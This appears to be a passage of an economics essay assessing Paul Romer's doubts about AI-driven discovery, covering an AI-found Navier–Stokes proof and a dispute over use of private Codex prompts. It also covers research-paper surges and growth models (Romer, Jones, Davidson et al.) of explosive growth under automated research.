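AI's record in mathematics is the clearest evidence against the doubts about discovery in Romer's co-written Fortune article. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof solved one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three within a day because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints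 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported.

A proof is an idea in Romer's sense, so machines can find valuable ideas without the human feelings that he and his co-authors thought creativity required. But mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without building anything or waiting for a patient to recover. A theorem may also take decades to affect output per hour, if it ever does.

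Romer treated these events as a dispute about honesty. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and had used Codex. Buckmaster asked whether his private Codex sessions had shaped OpenAI's proof. Live Science reported that OpenAI denied seeing the work and said his recent prompts could not have influenced its model.

Romer wrote three blog posts that autumn, two of them about AI companies. He wrote that OpenAI "almost surely exploited" what the two men had typed into Codex, that Buckmaster was trustworthy, and that nobody should accept anything Sam Altman says as true. He also pointed to a letter in which more than 1,800 mathematicians protested against "research misconduct" by AI companies. In the third post, *2026 Nobel Prizes for Hall and Woodford*, he congratulated two economists.

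Reputation is a reasonable guide to whom to believe, but it can't establish what went into a model. OpenAI's records could. But even an unproven suspicion may do harm. The economist Dean Baker, in *AI Didn't Steal the Mathematician's Work, Sam Altman Did* (2026), argued that science depends on people sharing unfinished work and trusting others to credit it. If mathematicians start keeping their work secret from AI companies, and perhaps from each other, fewer people will be able to build on it. This is the strongest support so far for Romer's newer worry.

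The number of papers is also a problem. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and arXiv's moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, Times Higher Education reported. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025, 75% more than two years earlier, which made it harder for volunteer reviewers to check each one closely, according to Fortune (2026).

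Romer has long held that dead ends far outnumber useful discoveries, so extra papers help only if someone can pick out the good ones. In mathematics, a proof checker can do part of this sorting with little effort, but most other fields have no comparable tool.

Digital signatures would help less here than Romer might hope. One of the best-known studies of AI in research, a paper by an MIT doctoral student, reported that AI had greatly increased the number of materials that a company's scientists discovered. MIT later said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the research, and asked for the paper to be marked as withdrawn. The student's name had been on the paper from the start, so it would have passed a signature check.

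## If machines do the research: Romer and the economists who expect faster growth

Romer twice suggested, well before the current boom, that computers could speed up discovery. In 1995 he told Forbes ASAP that computers might permanently make search and discovery pay better relative to manufacturing. A very large share of people would then work on discovery, as they did at Microsoft, and discovery and growth would be permanently faster. "Things might never settle back down," he said, according to an extract in Elon University's database of predictions.

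People would still make the discoveries in this scenario. In terms of Romer's 1990 equation, computers would raise growth by freeing people from factories to do research. Romer said only that this might happen, but he came close to predicting the kind of permanent change that he later criticised commentators for seeing in the internet boom.

Romer's other remark, in a 2015 blog post titled *Speeding Up*, is more direct. He recalled the idea behind his doctoral thesis, that the more people know, the easier it becomes to discover more, and added, "Machine learning might be an example of this." He did not elaborate, so he could have meant a tool that helps researchers or a machine that replaces them.

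Romer does not appear to have publicly discussed explosive growth or what would happen if machines did all the research. His position on both has to be inferred from his theory and his other remarks about AI.

### His equation with machines as researchers

Suppose the stock of ideas grows by 2% a year, and then machines take over all the research and increase research effort by 10% a year. In Romer's 1990 equation, the growth rate of ideas rises in proportion to effort, so it would reach about 5.2% after ten years and 13.5% after twenty. Human researchers could hardly multiply that fast for long, since each one takes more than 20 years to raise and train.

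Growth could accelerate even more if research paid for its own expansion. New ideas raise output, and people can spend part of the extra output on more research machines. If research effort rises in exact proportion to the stock of ideas, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c × A²

Here c is a constant, and the growth rate is c × A, so the growth rate doubles whenever the stock of ideas doubles. Starting from 2%, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second takes 12.5, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The stock of ideas therefore becomes infinite after 50 years, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could reach it, so the result means only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of energy, held it back.

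Both results depend on Romer's assumption that existing ideas help researchers in full proportion to their number. Jones's semi-endogenous version relaxes it:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, whether people or machines supply it. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Romer's 1990 model sets both to 1. If φ is less than 1, steady growth requires ever more effort. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder.

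With λ at 1 and φ at −1, ideas eventually grow half as fast as research effort, so effort that rises by 4% a year produces 2% growth. If machines make research effort rise by 10% a year instead, growth climbs towards 5% and levels off. In Romer's version, growth would pass 13% within 20 years and keep rising.

The singularity also becomes harder to reach. If R is proportional to A, the number of new ideas per year is proportional to A^(λ + φ), and the stock of ideas becomes infinite in a finite time only if λ + φ exceeds 1. With λ at 0.8 and φ at 0.5, the sum is 1.3 and the singularity arrives after about 167 years instead of 50. If φ is 0.1 instead, the sum is 0.9 and growth gradually slows.

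Romer wrote in the 2015 post that Jones had argued "convincingly" for a fishing-out effect, in which "the more you know, the harder it is to discover new things." Taken literally, that makes φ negative. Since λ is normally no higher than 1, their sum cannot exceed 1. So the theory as Romer later accepted it does not imply a singularity even if machines do all the research, unless the number of machines grows faster than the stock of ideas.

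He also pointed out that his model and Jones's have similar implications over periods of about a century. That is reasonable for human researchers, whose numbers change slowly. For machines whose numbers rise by 10% a year, the models' implications differ greatly within 20 years.

### How much of the work stays human

Machines might also be unable to do all of the research. Suppose half of a project's time goes on steps that only people can do and that no other step can replace. Even if machines complete the other half instantly, the project takes half as long as before. The same researchers can then finish twice as many projects, so growth in the 1990 equation rises from 2% to 4%, and adding more machines can't raise it further. Machines only ten times faster than people would already raise growth to 3.6%.

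Romer's scepticism is compatible with his theory if he expects humans to keep doing a large share of research. He can accept that fully automating research would speed up growth while denying that current systems come close to doing so. Some of his remarks support this reading. According to Lemm, he told the Lindau meeting in 2025 that the current generation of AI might be limited, which leaves open the possibility that later generations could do more.

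But he went further in the 2024 podcast for MIT Sloan Management Review, saying that tools had always made people more powerful while keeping them in the loop, and that this was "the way it will always be". If he meant this literally, he thinks full automation will never happen. The difficulty of removing people from the loop today does not establish that it never will.

We also can't conclude much about growth from a permanent human role. If people must do a tenth of the work instead of half, the same calculation caps growth at 20% a year, which would double output in less than four years. Romer would need to show that the human share will stay large, not only that it will never reach zero.

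### Whether partial automation is enough

The strongest reply to Romer is that growth could explode even if people kept doing most of the work. The half-and-half calculation assumes that extra machine work can never make up for scarce human work, but sometimes it can. Suppose doctors must test every new drug on patients, and one candidate in ten works. If AI chooses better candidates, so that one in five works, the same doctors find twice as many useful drugs, even though each trial takes as long as before. This gain is limited too, because the success rate cannot rise above 100%, but it could reach tenfold.

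Economists often go further and assume that more machine work always increases research output, without limit. In a common version, if machines do half of the tasks, 100 times as much machine work produces ten times as much research. Jones's condition for a singularity then becomes λ × f + φ > 1, where f is the share of research tasks that machines do. If λ is 1, machines need to do more than 10% of the tasks when φ is 0.9, and more than half when φ is 0.5.

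In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the researcher Tom Davidson asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year or more this century. The report brought the possibility of such explosive growth to wider attention. Jones commented on the report, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, reviewed a draft.

Davidson and Korinek returned to the question in January 2026 with Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, includes two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps others (better chips, for example, help people develop better software), and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two together are strong enough to outweigh the fact that ideas get harder to find.

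The second kind of feedback can make research machines multiply faster than ideas, the exception that Jones's equation allows. A warehouse gains very little from its fiftieth forklift, partly because it runs out of drivers. If forklifts drove themselves, the owner could keep adding them, and society could spend some of the extra output on research.

Davidson and his co-authors ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks if automation is spread evenly across the economy, including production as well as research. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating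 one in final goods production, because the returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly than those in other sectors.

Those thresholds depend heavily on how well machine work can substitute for human work. If the other 87% of research time stayed the same, automating 13% would make research about 15% faster and raise growth from 2% to 2.3%. Davidson and his co-authors consider such bottlenecks and find that growth still explodes if automation advances fast enough that machines keep taking over the steps that hold up the rest.

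This reply refutes a common inference from Romer's argument, that growth can't accelerate much while people remain in the loop. He told the podcast hosts to look for cases in which people had left the loop entirely, but large gains could come well before that. According to World Commerce Review, each further step in automation matters more than the last, so disappointing growth early on would be a poor guide to later growth.

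But the simulation assumes that AI will automate software research and works out the consequences. Davidson and his co-authors therefore disagree with Romer about what AI can do, and probably also about how research works, since they think a few slow human steps need not prevent an explosion. Romer has not said how far he thinks machine work can make up for human work, which matters more here than whether a person is always involved.

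### Weak links between ideas and output

Even a large number of good ideas might raise output slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones accepts that machines may one day perform every task a person can, and that growth could accelerate as a result. But he expects weak links, the tasks that remain slow when others are automated, to delay that acceleration. A person with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion.

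The arithmetic is the same as for half-automated research. In one of Jones's examples, an unlimited supply of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software accounts for about 2% of American output and people would still need food, houses and hospital beds.

Jones (2026) gave other examples in a February talk based on the same work. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating that part can make the rest more valuable.

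Romer had made much the same argument about the internet in a 2003 interview with CIO Insight. He suggested asking ordinary consumers what they spend money on, such as housing, food and clothing, and then how much the internet directly affected any of it. He granted that books and mortgage refinancing had become somewhat cheaper. He and Jones therefore largely agree on how ideas become output.

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti divided production into tasks and estimated that about half of past economic growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their presentation at Princeton. In a preliminary version of their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they calculate that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a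 machine's productivity doubles relative to a worker's in about 24 years. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines that keep getting better.

They then simulated the future with weak links in both production and research. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports that output is only 4% higher by 2040, an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, and that explosive growth may become detectable some time after 2100. Jones's summary was that growth could explode, "but slowly!" Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the version of Jones's essay published that summer.

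The forecast is very sensitive to how quickly machines improve and take over new tasks. In the fastest scenario, AI brings the rapid progress of computer chips to the whole economy, and growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones does. So growth could still be very fast despite weak links, depending on how long each one lasts.

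Jones differs from Romer mainly about what AI will eventually be able to do. He expects it to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he also takes seriously a more pessimistic possibility, closer to Romer's view. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Perhaps each of these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. AI could then be extremely valuable without visibly speeding up growth.

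Both Jones and Korinek now work at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Jones is on leave from Stanford to join Anthropic's research institute, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Korinek joined its economic research team in March 2026, after the paper on explosive growth had come out, according to The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. Anthropic could benefit if investors expected AI to transform the economy, but that can hardly explain both forecasts, since Jones expects modest effects for a decade or two and Korinek's paper describes a possible singularity within six years.

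Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas took a position between these in September 2026. They expected growth of 4–5% a year and thought 10% extremely unlikely. At 4–5%, output doubles every 14 to 18 years instead of every 35, which is surely the much faster growth that Romer doubts. They seem to disagree with Romer about how much AI can do, but the low probability they give to 10% suggests that they, like him, expect serious obstacles to turning new technology into output.

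Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, is closer to Romer on growth over the next decade. He reached his low estimate by multiplying the share of work that AI can profitably take over by the savings on that work. If that share is small, even large savings would add little to total output. He and Romer disagree more about where to look for AI's effects than about what it can soon do. Acemoglu's calculation covers existing work, whereas in Romer's theory lasting growth comes from new ideas. If machines became good at finding new ideas, those ideas could matter far more than the savings.

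Acemoglu is concerned about AI despite his low forecast. In July 2026, he and fifteen other Nobel laureates signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which announced the statement, he called for people to redirect AI so that it benefits workers and society.
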